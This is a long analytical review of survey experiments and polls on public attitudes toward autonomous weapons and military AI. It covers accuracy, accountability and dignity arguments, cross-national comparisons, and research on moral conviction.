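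The written answers are weak evidence against this. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone gave reasons to do with mistakes, such as "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." But they had just read that the attackers might mistake civilians for targets, and had read nothing about morality or punishment, so some were probably repeating the only drawback they had been shown. The Ipsos poll had the opposite problem, because its list of concerns left out civilians.

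In the highly unequal group, a third of participants chose the pilot's drone even though they had read that it was substantially more likely to kill civilians. The larger safety advantage raised support for the autonomous drone by only five percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −5 to 14 points. Some of the third who chose the pilot's drone must have skimmed or disbelieved the figures. The rest presumably held an objection that better technology would not remove, and the campaign could count on them if the weapons became reliable. The experiment cannot separate these two kinds of people, so a third is closer to a ceiling on the share with such an objection than to an estimate of it.

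### Who would answer for a mistake

The sentence about accountable officers made little difference to people's choices. Of those who read it, 16 per cent chose the autonomous drone, against 14 per cent of those who read only the equal-risk text (odds ratio 1.22). A difference that small would often arise by chance. With fewer than 200 people in one group and just over 200 in the other, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about ten, so this comparison could have missed a moderate effect. But the researchers repeated it in another survey, of 1,037 Americans, and again found no significant effect.

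In that survey, they asked people to compare the two drones in several respects. Most people saw the problem that the accountability argument describes. 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone morally responsible. However, these people were no more likely than others to choose the pilot.

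This second finding is the stronger evidence against the argument's power to persuade. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports odds ratios of 0.991 for legal accountability and 0.979 for moral responsibility, both very close to 1. The p-values imply confidence intervals of roughly 0.83 to 1.18, narrow enough to rule out a strong link. The finding also changes how to read the Ipsos polls, in which about half of the opponents chose "unaccountable" as a concern, because the Americans in this survey held the same belief about as often whichever drone they preferred.

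In the control group of the main experiment, only eight of 216 people mentioned responsibility unprompted when they explained their choice. The researchers conclude that responsibility does not automatically come to mind, but they warn against taking the null result as proof that the public is indifferent to it.

That warning is justified because the sentence about officers was meant to reassure readers and doesn't seem to have done so. In the survey of 1,037 people, those who read it found it just as hard to hold someone accountable for the autonomous drone's victims as those who had not. Because the sentence did not change this belief, it cannot show what would happen if the belief changed. Perhaps readers thought that armies always promise to punish wrongdoing. The sentence also applied whichever drone the commander chose, so it gave readers no particular reason to trust the autonomous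 one.

More importantly for campaigners, no group read a warning, such as that a court would have to acquit everyone involved in a massacre because no person had chosen the victims. People who assume that somebody will always be punished might react strongly to learning this. The sentence about the officers tests whether relieving a worry about accountability increases support for the weapons, which gives little evidence about whether raising that worry would reduce support.

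*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an online study of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, used a scenario that makes the accountability problem harder to ignore. In the scenario, which comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a general sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy factory, but it instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. In half the versions the pilot is an experienced human, and in the other half it is an AI system that can make its own decisions. Readers of this scenario know that a crime has happened and must consider who, if anyone, is responsible, whereas readers in the Prague experiment had only a hint that something might go wrong. A survey that told such a story and then asked which weapon armies should be allowed to use would test the accountability argument more fairly.

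### The dignity scale

The researchers did not write a text about dignity. They reasoned that concern for dignity depends on the nature of the weapon, not the circumstances of the strike, so the scenario had nothing to vary. Instead, they contacted the same participants a month later, and 836 of the 999 answered three more questions.

Participants rated their agreement, from one to six, that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They then read that their government was considering an autonomous machine to execute prisoners, and rated their agreement that this would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each person's score for "human dignity concern" was the average of the three answers.

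People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This link remained when the researchers controlled for background, politics, attitudes to robots and approval of drone strikes, but disappeared when they weighted the sample to match the population. The researchers think this may be because somewhat fewer young people answered the second survey.

Even if the link were strong, it would not show that the dignity argument changes minds, because the researchers measured people's concern about dignity but did not try to change it. People who score high may be more religious, more pacifist or more suspicious of the army, which may explain their choice of drone. Also, people who had chosen the human pilot in June had a motive to give answers in July that fitted that choice.

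The statement about only humans killing humans is a particular problem because it nearly restates the choice itself. Anyone who believes it should pick the pilot over the program. The statement about terrorists is too loosely connected to the choice, since one can believe that terrorists deserve dignity and see no difference between a pilot's missile and a program's. The statement about the execution machine is closest to the dignity argument, though prisoners are already in the state's power and fighters are not. Because the score averages the three answers, one can't tell from it whether the statement that nearly restates the choice produced the whole correlation.

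The researchers then checked whether the link between dignity and choice held in each experimental group. It was not significant in either group in which the autonomous drone was safer for civilians. A null result in a group of fewer than 200 people would normally be weak evidence, but the link should have been easiest to detect in these two groups because their members divided fairly evenly between the drones. In the control group, only 16 people chose the autonomous one. The link therefore probably did weaken when the autonomous drone was safer.

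Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka read this as a sign that people will set dignity aside for accuracy. It could also mean that people who care about dignity care about civilians too, and chose the drone that would kill fewer of them. These respondents may still think killing by machine is wrong, but they judged more civilian deaths to be worse.

### Ethics without the word "dignity"

The dignity argument had its worst result in the survey of 1,037 people. When asked whether the autonomous drone was better or worse than the remote-controlled one for human dignity, 71 per cent saw no difference. The minority who thought death by autonomous drone was less dignified were no more likely to choose the remote-controlled drone.

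Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum had found a similar result with a different method in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). Each participant read about either a human-operated or an autonomous drone guarding a supply convoy in Iraq, and judged only that drone. Civilian respondents rated the two drones equally for human dignity, although they were more anxious about what the autonomous one might do in future. Since nobody had to compare the drones, the wording of a comparison is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference in dignity ratings.

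But in the survey of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it, and those people were more likely to choose the pilot. The researchers also compared eight possible considerations in one analysis. Three predicted the choice: how likely the drone was to mistake civilians for targets, how likely it was to accomplish its mission, and how ethical the killing was. Legal accountability, moral responsibility, dignity, cost and the effect on leaders' restraint in using force did not predict it. The analysis included about 160 people, so it could easily have missed a weaker influence.

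The control group's written answers are consistent with this. Some people objected on principle, writing that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that "Humans have compassion, computers don't", but none used the word "dignity" or complained that the machine treated its victims as objects. One respondent wrote that the autonomous drone was more likely to kill civilians because a human "can make the moral choice not to fire", combining the accuracy argument with the moral one.

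A moral objection seems to influence some Americans, but they don't seem to connect it with dignity. They may understand dignity as something a dying person has or lacks, in which case death by missile is equally undignified whoever fires it, much as Ariadna Pop argued. The philosophers' dignity argument, that a machine cannot grasp the worth of the life it takes, is closer to what people wrote about compassion. A survey that uses only the word "dignity" may miss support for that argument.

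Campaigners often put the point more concretely. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes a 2024 warning by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that such technology can "dehumanize" people and reduce them "to data points". Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did not test that language. PRCP's summary of their study, *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, nevertheless reports that concerns about dignity had "limited impact on opposition". The experiment could have measured an impact if one group had read the argument and another had not.

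### Why the experiment does not rank the arguments

*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that, of the three concerns, the one about accidents has the strongest association with Americans' attitudes. This describes the results correctly, but the researchers presented accuracy as a number and accountability as a sentence, and they measured dignity with a questionnaire. Comparing the arguments as messages would require giving each one to a different group, in texts of similar length and force, and then asking everyone the same question.

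Even the accuracy texts didn't make the campaign's accuracy argument, because their figures all showed the autonomous drone to be at least as accurate as the remote-controlled one. The survey could hardly have detected the effect of a warning anyway, because only 7 per cent of the control group had chosen the autonomous drone, which left almost no support to lose. The experiment therefore shows what could erode opposition to the weapons, but not whether talk of civilian deaths would strengthen that opposition or win over people who have no view.

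Participants also had to take the figures as given, as in Horowitz's scenarios. In a real dispute the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer, and campaigners would object, for example, that the tests took place in a desert with no civilians present. The researchers partly shared Carpenter's worries about priming. They cited an article by her and two colleagues on how survey experiments can make Americans more accepting of war crimes, and ended the experiment with a short text meant to undo any such effect.

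The experiment asked people to choose a drone for one commander's strike, not to decide whether armies should have autonomous drones at all. Someone who picked the safer drone in the Nigerian village could still want a treaty. It is also possible to reject the autonomous drone in this scenario and still support developing such weapons, since far more Americans favour developing them in polls than the 7 per cent who chose one here. The share of people who chose the autonomous drone is therefore only weak evidence of whether the public supports a ban.

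The sample was less of a problem. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 63 per cent had a university degree, compared with 48 per cent in the US Census Bureau figure the researchers used. The researchers set quotas of about a third each for Republicans, Democrats and independents, which left independents underrepresented. Flaws of this size can produce or hide an effect of a few points, as with the equal-risk text and the dignity scale, but not an effect of 48 points. A later experiment, described by the Peace Research Center Prague, found that people in all four countries studied responded to the risk figures in similar ways.

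Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn the campaign that if autonomous weapons come to distinguish civilians from fighters better than human-operated ones do, the public will support them and limits on the weapons may not last. That prediction is too sweeping, because a third of the people who read about a large safety advantage still refused the autonomous drone. But a campaign that relied on accuracy alone could lose much of its support if the weapons did well in tests. The researchers recommend a balanced combination of arguments about accidents and arguments about the immorality of killing by machine. None of their groups read such a combination, or any moral argument, so they inferred the recommendation from the accuracy results and a correlation.

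## Studies of opinion outside the United States

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested only Americans in 2022, like almost everyone else who had run experiments on autonomous weapons. Americans may be a special case because their armed forces acquired armed drones in 2001, three years before any other country's, and people used to such weapons may judge them differently. Researchers have since tested whether the American findings hold in Europe, Asia and South America.

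### Risk to civilians in four countries

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. As in 2022, they varied what people read about the risk that the weapons would hit the wrong targets. They also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

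The Peace Research Center Prague explains that the new experiment varied the enemy because earlier scenarios often involved terrorists, which may have raised approval artificially. The 2022 scenario, which featured a Boko Haram camp, was open to that objection. In the new experiment the enemy's identity made no significant difference to support, so the objection is now much weaker. But the alternative to terrorists was an aggressive state, so the result doesn't show how people would judge autonomous weapons in a war they thought unjust.

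Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more favourable to autonomous weapons overall. People can start from different positions and still react to a fact in the same way. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of Germans and 25 per cent of Chinese might accept an autonomous drone when they know nothing about its accuracy, and learning that it is safer for civilians might add 40 points in both countries. Campaigners against these weapons would then start with fewer allies in China, but a claim about civilians would matter as much there as in Germany.

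The experiment did not cover accountability or dignity, so the finding that these two arguments did little to explain people's choice of drone still comes only from American respondents.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Chinese respondents also stood out in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 internet users per country to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

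Three of the uses involved no killing. AI analysed satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommended safe evacuation routes, or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications. In the other three, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested ways to attack during combat, or ran a defence system that detected and destroyed enemy units "without human intervention". The researchers chose the uses so that, within each set, AI took over progressively more of the decision.

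People in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, removing the human lowered ratings the most. Americans rated AI that identifies targets 4.85, AI that suggests attacks 4.83, and the fully autonomous system only 4.31. They seem to have objected more to removing the human than to using AI in a decision to kill.

The table compares ratings of the least and most autonomous of these systems with agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. The last column gives the share of respondents who did not rate the most autonomous system, usually because they chose "cannot assess".

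| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide | Did not rate the autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 | 10% |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 | 10% |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 | 20% |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 | 25% |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 | 33% |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 | 22% |
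| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 | 15% |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 | 25% |
| Britain | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 | 23% |

The two middle columns are hard to reconcile. Spaniards agreed almost unanimously that machines should never make life-and-death decisions on their own, yet on average they rated a machine that does so as fairly appropriate. Many people must have given both answers. Calling the machine a defence system probably reassured some of them. Others may have agreed with the principle because it sounds right, then judged this system on its merits. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would have mattered more if the question had described an attacking weapon.

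The averages also overstate public tolerance because they leave out everyone who gave no rating. The people who rated none of the six uses tended to be older and less educated, were more often women, and scored higher on principled opposition to lethal autonomy. In France, a third of respondents did not rate the autonomous system. If they had given it an average of 3, the French figure would have fallen from 4.42 to about 3.96, just below the middle of the scale. The correction would be much smaller in China and Taiwan, where few people declined to answer, so the gap between those publics and the Europeans may be wider than the table shows.

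Small differences between countries mean little. People in different countries may use the same scale differently, and Jungherr and colleagues found in statistical checks that the country averages are only roughly comparable.

Still, the high Chinese rating fits the other evidence. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, 32 per cent of Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons, against 22 per cent across all countries. Of the nine publics surveyed in 2026, the Chinese had the highest average scores for perceived benefits of AI and for hawkishness, or readiness to accept military force, and the lowest for perceived risks of AI and principled opposition to lethal autonomy. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise military technology in a survey.

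Differences in how many optimists or hawks a country has accounted for about half of the variation in support between countries. But only about 5 per cent of all the variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. So two Germans chosen at random will probably disagree more than the average German and the average Italian do.

### Which attitudes go with support

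Jungherr and colleagues used regression to find out who supports military AI. Regression estimates how much support differs between people who differ in one attitude but are alike in the other attitudes and in age, gender and education. The next table shows how many points higher or lower on the seven-point scale support tends to be among people who score one standard deviation above the average on each attitude. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, about 1.4 points for perceived benefits.

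| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| AI is risky | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Perceived benefits of AI had by far the strongest link with support, although the questions about benefits did not mention war. They asked whether AI would help the economy, government planning, parties' communication with voters and humanity's response to existential threats. Jungherr and colleagues infer that everyday experience of AI may matter more than fear of killer robots. That inference goes beyond their data, which cover people's beliefs about AI but not their experience with it.

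Principled opposition had no link with support for the six uses taken together. This is not very surprising, since someone can object to machines that kill without objecting to machines that look at satellite pictures. In a separate analysis of the autonomous system, which was not planned in advance, the link was clearly negative.

Even so, the link was weak for an attitude that almost amounts to rejecting the system. The three statements that made up the score included the one in the first table, that machines should never decide without human control, and another that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. A belief that most people share can explain why the autonomous system came last in every country, but not much about why some people rated it higher than others did. This is only part of the explanation, because scores for principled opposition varied nearly as much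 as scores for perceived benefits. Many people who accept the principle probably also don't apply it to every system that breaks it.

Like the dignity scores in the 2022 experiment, these figures show associations, which may not be effects. Thinking that AI benefits society may make people favour military AI. But admiring Ukraine's drones may also have persuaded people that AI is good, or trust in their own government may have made them optimistic about both AI and its military use. Regression can adjust for other attitudes only if the survey measured them. Neither campaigners nor governments can therefore conclude that changing people's enthusiasm for AI would change their views on autonomous weapons.

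### Why people who fear AI were more favourable

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who considered AI riskier gave military AI slightly higher ratings, though the researchers had predicted that such people would be less willing to see armies use it. This link was fairly similar across countries. The study measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed with statements about unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

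Among people who see equal benefits in AI, those who see more danger tend to be slightly more in favour of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that they may expect rival countries to develop the technology anyway, and so think that an army without it would be vulnerable. Alternatively, people who see both great benefits and great risks may regard AI as important, while those who see little of either may regard it as hype that armies can do without.

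Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers for most questions, whatever the content. They would score high on benefits, risks and support alike, so the survey would show a link between fear and support even if the two were unrelated. The same habit would hide part of the negative link between principled opposition and support. Ipsos removed respondents who gave the same answer to every question in a set, but that catches only the extreme cases.

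A survey experiment could separate these explanations by comparing a plain warning about AI with one that also mentioned rival armies.

### Drone strikes in Italy, Poland and Germany

In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) used survey experiments to test whether Europeans react to ordinary drone strikes as Americans had in earlier studies. They suspected that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shaped Americans' view of drones, which US forces used mainly against terrorists. In 2022 they surveyed 5,485 people, with one sample each in Poland and Germany and two in Italy.

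All respondents read an invented news article in which al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and tried to bomb an airliner from the respondents' country, and their government was planning to attack the bases. One group read that paratroopers would attack, and another that drones would. Three more groups read that drones would attack and that none of their country's soldiers would be at risk. One of these three also read that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and another that the targets behaved like terrorists, for example by going to a meeting with community elders, but "may not be confirmed terrorists". Respondents then rated the plan from 1 (definitely do not attack) to 7 (definitely attack).

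Across all samples, average support was 3.77 for the paratroopers and 4.00 for the drones. Telling people that their soldiers would be safe raised support for the drones only to 4.06. People rated the likelihood that the attack would kill soldiers from their own country at 5.07 out of 7 for paratroopers, 3.99 for drones and 3.46 for drones with the reassurance. Unlike the 2022 American sentence about accountable officers, the reassurance changed the belief it was aimed at, but support still barely moved.

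Alparone and colleagues suggest that concern for soldiers' lives may influence opinion less in Europe than in the United States, where the Vietnam War had a lasting effect. That would fit Horowitz's finding that Americans were more supportive of autonomous weapons that protected their troops. But Alparone and colleagues had no American group for comparison. Their respondents also already knew that drones spare soldiers, so being reminded of it may have added too little to change their opinions.

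Warnings about the victims lowered support by more than replacing paratroopers with drones raised it. Support fell by 0.27 standard deviations after the sentence about civilian deaths and by 0.23 after the one about unconfirmed targets. Answers had a standard deviation of about 2.15 points, so support fell by about 0.6 and 0.5 points. The article describes the first fall as more than a point, which doesn't match its own effect size, but the comparison with drones holds for either figure. The warning about unconfirmed targets had no significant effect in the first Italian sample, which contained too many young people.

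Alparone and colleagues call these sentences ethical and moral, but both correspond to the accuracy argument, and no participant read an objection that would also apply to a perfectly accurate strike. The study therefore gives no support to the dignity argument, although a reader who saw only the phrase "moral framing" might think it does.

Unlike the 2022 American experiment, this study had people read a warning against the weapon, and their initial support was high enough to fall. Nobody gave people such a warning about autonomous weapons, so applying the result to those weapons assumes that people would respond similarly. That assumption is reasonable because the warning concerned who died, not how the drone worked.

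The researchers conclude that the spread of drones may meet little public resistance if governments follow the law of war as far as they can. The averages are less encouraging for governments, since support for the drone strike was 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, in a scenario where terrorists had just tried to blow up an airliner.

### What people in France, India, Japan and the United States wrote

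*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) examines whether stories from English-language films and books shape views of autonomous weapons in other cultures. YouGov surveyed slightly more than 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents could use their own words, whereas an experiment shows reactions only to sentences the researchers chose.

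Respondents first read descriptions of four kinds of story. In one, AI produces smarter weapons that can launch attacks and protect their makers. In another, a superintelligent machine overthrows humanity. The other two were about machines as companions and about what it means to be human. In all four countries, more respondents named the story about smarter weapons than any other as an influence on their thinking. A third of Japanese respondents said none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent of Indian respondents.

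Respondents then wrote about what the stories overlooked and whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. Bode and colleagues sorted these answers by theme. They did no statistical tests and present the results as first impressions of how people talk about the subject.

Most written responses were negative, except in India. American respondents worried especially about malfunctions and about AI in the hands of the wrong people. One wrote that "one powerful person having control of weaponised AI could be very dangerous", which is close to the proliferation argument. French respondents worried about losing control of the machines and about malicious use. Several Japanese respondents objected to war itself, with or without AI. Indian respondents were more hopeful, and some expected AI to help their army protect people.

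Fear of malicious people was so prominent that Bode and colleagues suggested the Terminator image may be less influential than many assume. Young and Carpenter had reached a similar conclusion about Americans by experiment. Respondents also wrote little about accountability or dignity. None of the themes the researchers used to sort the answers is specifically about either, though one is called "ethics". This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked about stories and regulation, not reasons for opposing the weapons.

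The most important result may be that many people could not explain how popular culture had influenced their views on regulation. When asked, 76 per cent of the Japanese, 58 per cent of the French, half of the Indians and 42 per cent of the Americans answered that they did not know. Another 15 per cent of the Indian answers were useless, some because people had pasted in text from the internet or apparently from a chatbot. Most people would struggle to explain how films had shaped their politics, but the answers do suggest that opposition in polls often comes from people who have thought little about the weapons, as Horowitz had argued about Americans. Like Horowitz, Bode and colleagues question how far such polls can establish what the public conscience demands under the Martens Clause.

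### Publics that researchers have not reached

The most consistent finding across countries is that people care about who gets hit. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong people changed support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and for drone strikes in Italy, Poland and Germany. The overall level of support varies more between countries, and the appeal of protecting one's own soldiers may too.

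None of these experiments surveyed people in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia, although the hypothetical strikes take place in Nigeria and Yemen. People who live where armies use such weapons might care less about a small difference in error rates and more about who would compensate victims or punish those responsible after a mistake. The experiments also left out Ukrainians, who have seen more of drone warfare than almost anyone and might value a weapon that keeps their own soldiers alive. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge leaving out people in active war zones and in Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

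Some of these gaps are hard to close. Bode and colleagues planned to survey China and Russia, but YouGov did not obtain the necessary legal approval there, so they chose France and India instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2023 study of how people use advice from machines in national security decisions, did survey urban adults in both countries through polling companies, as well as adults in South Korea and Japan. It shows that surveys on security topics are possible in China and Russia, though it was not about whether armies should have autonomous weapons.

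Opinion polls cover more countries than the experiments do. The 2024 Ipsos poll covered 27 countries on six continents, including South Africa, Colombia and Turkey. India is the most obvious place for a new experiment, because half of Indians in the 2018 Ipsos poll supported autonomous weapons and only 37 per cent opposed them. If a warning about civilian deaths reduced support there as it did in Italy or Poland, campaigners would have good reason to think the accuracy argument works even where supporters initially outnumber opponents.

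## How much opposition rests on moral conviction

In the 2022 experiment, most Americans preferred the human-piloted drone when both drones posed the same risk to civilians, but fewer than four in ten did when the piloted drone was modestly more dangerous. The study could not show whether moral belief lay behind the preference, because its dignity scale partly restated the choice. Michael Horowitz, who had argued with Carpenter about the public conscience, has since worked with Sarah Maxey, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago, on how much of the opposition is moral and whether moral opposition can change.

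### Four kinds of reasoning

Psychologists define a moral conviction as an attitude that a person sees as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, distinguish this from feeling strongly. Someone may care passionately about a football team without thinking it wrong to support another. People regard their moral convictions as true for everybody, and authorities and friends sway them less on these issues than on others. Luttrell and Togans (2020) found that more moralised attitudes tend to be more stable over time, though this varied by topic.

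Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of an attitude to autonomous weapons depends both on moral conviction and on whether people are concerned with the weapons' inherent characteristics or with the outcomes of using them. Combining these two dimensions gives four kinds of reasoning. An earlier draft (Horowitz and Maxey 2020) named four types based on morality and effectiveness, so those names fit the published dimensions only approximately. The objections in the table are invented examples, and the last column is inferred from the scheme, not from tests of persuasion.

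| Type | Moral conviction | Concerned with | Example of an objection | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral instinct | Yes | The weapon itself | "A machine should never decide to kill a person" | Little that concerns performance |
| Moral outcome | Yes | Results | "It is wrong to use a weapon that will kill innocent people" | Good evidence that it kills fewer of them |
| Technology sceptic | No | The weapon itself | "I don't trust computers with guns" | Familiarity with similar machines |
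| Operational outcome | No | Results | "They'll break down in battle" | Evidence that they work |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme with two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of American adults. They found that moral conviction was common and that opponents reasoned in different ways. Some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians.

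The finding on civilians fits the experiments, in which information about the risk of hitting the wrong people changed answers in every country studied. It also makes the Ipsos polls harder to interpret. Campaigners could assume that all the opponents who chose the statement about a moral line were of the moral instinct type, but the list had no item about civilian deaths, so a person of the moral outcome type would probably have chosen that statement too. The nine-country survey can't separate the two types either, because Jungherr and colleagues measured only principled opposition, not opposition that depends on results.

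Horowitz argued earlier that opinion might shift once politicians and generals spoke up for the weapons. If people with moral convictions are hard for authorities to influence, a general's endorsement should move them less than it moves technology sceptics, so the shift should be smaller where moral conviction is common. Evidence about civilian casualties could still persuade the moral outcome type, if it came from someone they believed.

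### Why a moral objection need not be fixed

*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review of research in psychology and neuroscience, reports the standard view that moral convictions resist cost-benefit analysis. Someone who thinks torture is wrong, for example, will not usually change their mind on hearing that it is cheap.

However, the firm conviction behind someone's opposition may not be about autonomous weapons themselves. Suppose a woman is certain that armies must avoid killing civilians when they can, and she opposes autonomous weapons because she expects them to kill more civilians than human soldiers would. If evidence convinced her that they kill fewer, the same conviction would give her a reason to support them.

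Only a moral absolutist rejects autonomous weapons whatever the facts. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a study of German opinion, defines moral absolutism as the view that some actions are intrinsically wrong irrespective of their consequences. It calls this position extreme, since most moral theories that recognise duties and prohibitions still give consequences some weight. Someone may therefore think it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill, but worth doing if it saves enough children. Unlike the woman in the example, this person still objects to an accurate weapon but thinks the lives saved outweigh the objection.

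People can also hold the same rule but disagree about what it covers. This may explain why many Spaniards in the nine-country survey held to their principle yet rated the autonomous system fairly favourably. Some may have reasoned that the officer who switches on a defence system has made the decision. A government could win such people over by describing the weapon differently, without improving it or changing their principles.

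### Aversion to particular kinds of weapon

People's stated reasons are an uncertain guide to what they would accept, so researchers also infer moral limits from choices. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, used a conjoint experiment to test whether Americans reject some weapons regardless of their effects. In this kind of experiment, respondents judge options that differ in several features, each set at random. Every weapon then appears about equally often with high and low casualties and with good and poor odds of success. Researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the answers by averaging over the others.

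In a January 2023 survey, 1,046 American adults saw a scenario in which Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. The US military was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for Chinese or Russian warships. A computer chose the country, one of six types of weapon, a 65 or 95 per cent chance of destroying the factory, and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each participant compared ten pairs of strikes, rating every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and then picking one from each pair. This produced about 20,000 ratings, but 20 answers from one person are less informative than single answers from 20 people.

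The weapon made a large difference even when casualties and the odds of success were the same. The regression results in *Too brutal for war* imply these average ratings for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 per cent chance of success.

| Weapon | Kills "some" people | Kills "a massive amount of" people |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.06 | 2.19 |
| Conventional | 2.90 | 2.18 |
| Cluster munitions | 2.67 | 1.97 |
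| Chemical | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Biological | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Nuclear | 1.78 | 1.48 |

Americans disapproved more of a nuclear strike that killed "some" people than of a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount". Even when a nuclear strike was more likely to destroy the target factory, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear alternative. Effectiveness mattered less than the type of weapon or the number of deaths. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent raised the average rating by 0.18 points, while raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57.

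Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties had the strongest influence. Their participants agreed, with 71 per cent calling the number of casualties very important to their decisions and 58 per cent saying the same of the type of weapon. But replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval by 0.91 points, more than the largest increase in casualties did. Such rankings depend on the options researchers include. Casualties might have had the larger effect if the deadliest strike had killed a million people, and certainly would have if the list had left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

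Allison and colleagues attribute the effect of weapon type to mental shortcuts. Most people know little about nuclear yields or nerve agents, but they associate the words "nuclear" and "chemical" with something horrific and indiscriminate, and they judge the strike accordingly. Fear of retaliation does not explain the pattern, because participants thought a counterattack about as likely after a conventional strike (87.1 per cent) as after a chemical one (87.6 per cent).

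Part of the aversion may still come from expected consequences. The word "some" is vague, and participants may have imagined more deaths when the weapon was a nuclear bomb, or thought of fallout, which the scenario did not mention. People who reject a type of weapon may thus belong to Horowitz and Maxey's moral instinct type, or they may suspect that the consequences are worse than the researchers described. The casualty figures also referred to "people", not civilians, so the experiment doesn't isolate concern for civilians, although the researchers describe it in those terms.

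The six types did not include autonomous weapons, which Allison and colleagues suggest for future research. It is therefore unknown whether Americans would place them near cyber attacks, which they preferred to all other strikes, or near chemical weapons. The 2022 drone experiment suggests that aversion to autonomous weapons is weaker than aversion to nuclear weapons, since a modest difference in civilian risk led most people to choose the machine. The comparison is rough, because the drone experiment weighed aversion against civilian risk, while Allison and colleagues weighed it against the odds of success.

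A majority of countries have banned cluster munitions, but the United States has not, and the Americans surveyed treated them much more like ordinary bombs than like poison gas. Fewer than a third strongly supported a ban on them, compared with more than two-thirds for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons may therefore do little to make people abhor them in countries that refuse to join.

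### How much better an AI weapon would have to be

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI, reports that most participants did not oppose AI, but that most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. The researchers infer that moral intuition comes first and reasoning follows. However, people are poor judges of what would persuade them, and it is easy to say that an unspecified benefit would not change one's mind.

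Chan and Kurtis (2026) quantify the benefit in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*. They registered their trial in May 2026, planned to survey about 1,500 American adults later that month, and have not yet published results.

The design has four groups of 375 people, two considering weapons and two considering AI judges. In each pair, one group reads about an AI system that acts without real-time human involvement, and the other reads about a system in which a human authorises each decision or can override it. Comparing the groups will show whether people object to AI in war specifically, to AI in any grave decision, or only to AI without a human in charge.

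Participants first choose between human decision-making and the AI system with no indication that their results differ. The researchers then offer improvements of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent until the participant accepts the AI. Anyone who still refuses at 30 per cent gets offers of 40, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and can refuse them all. In the weapons groups, the improvements concern military success, the protection of civilians, and cost, each in a separate series. The researchers also ask how much participants would give up on one of these measures for a gain on another, such as accepting more danger to civilians in exchange for greater military success.

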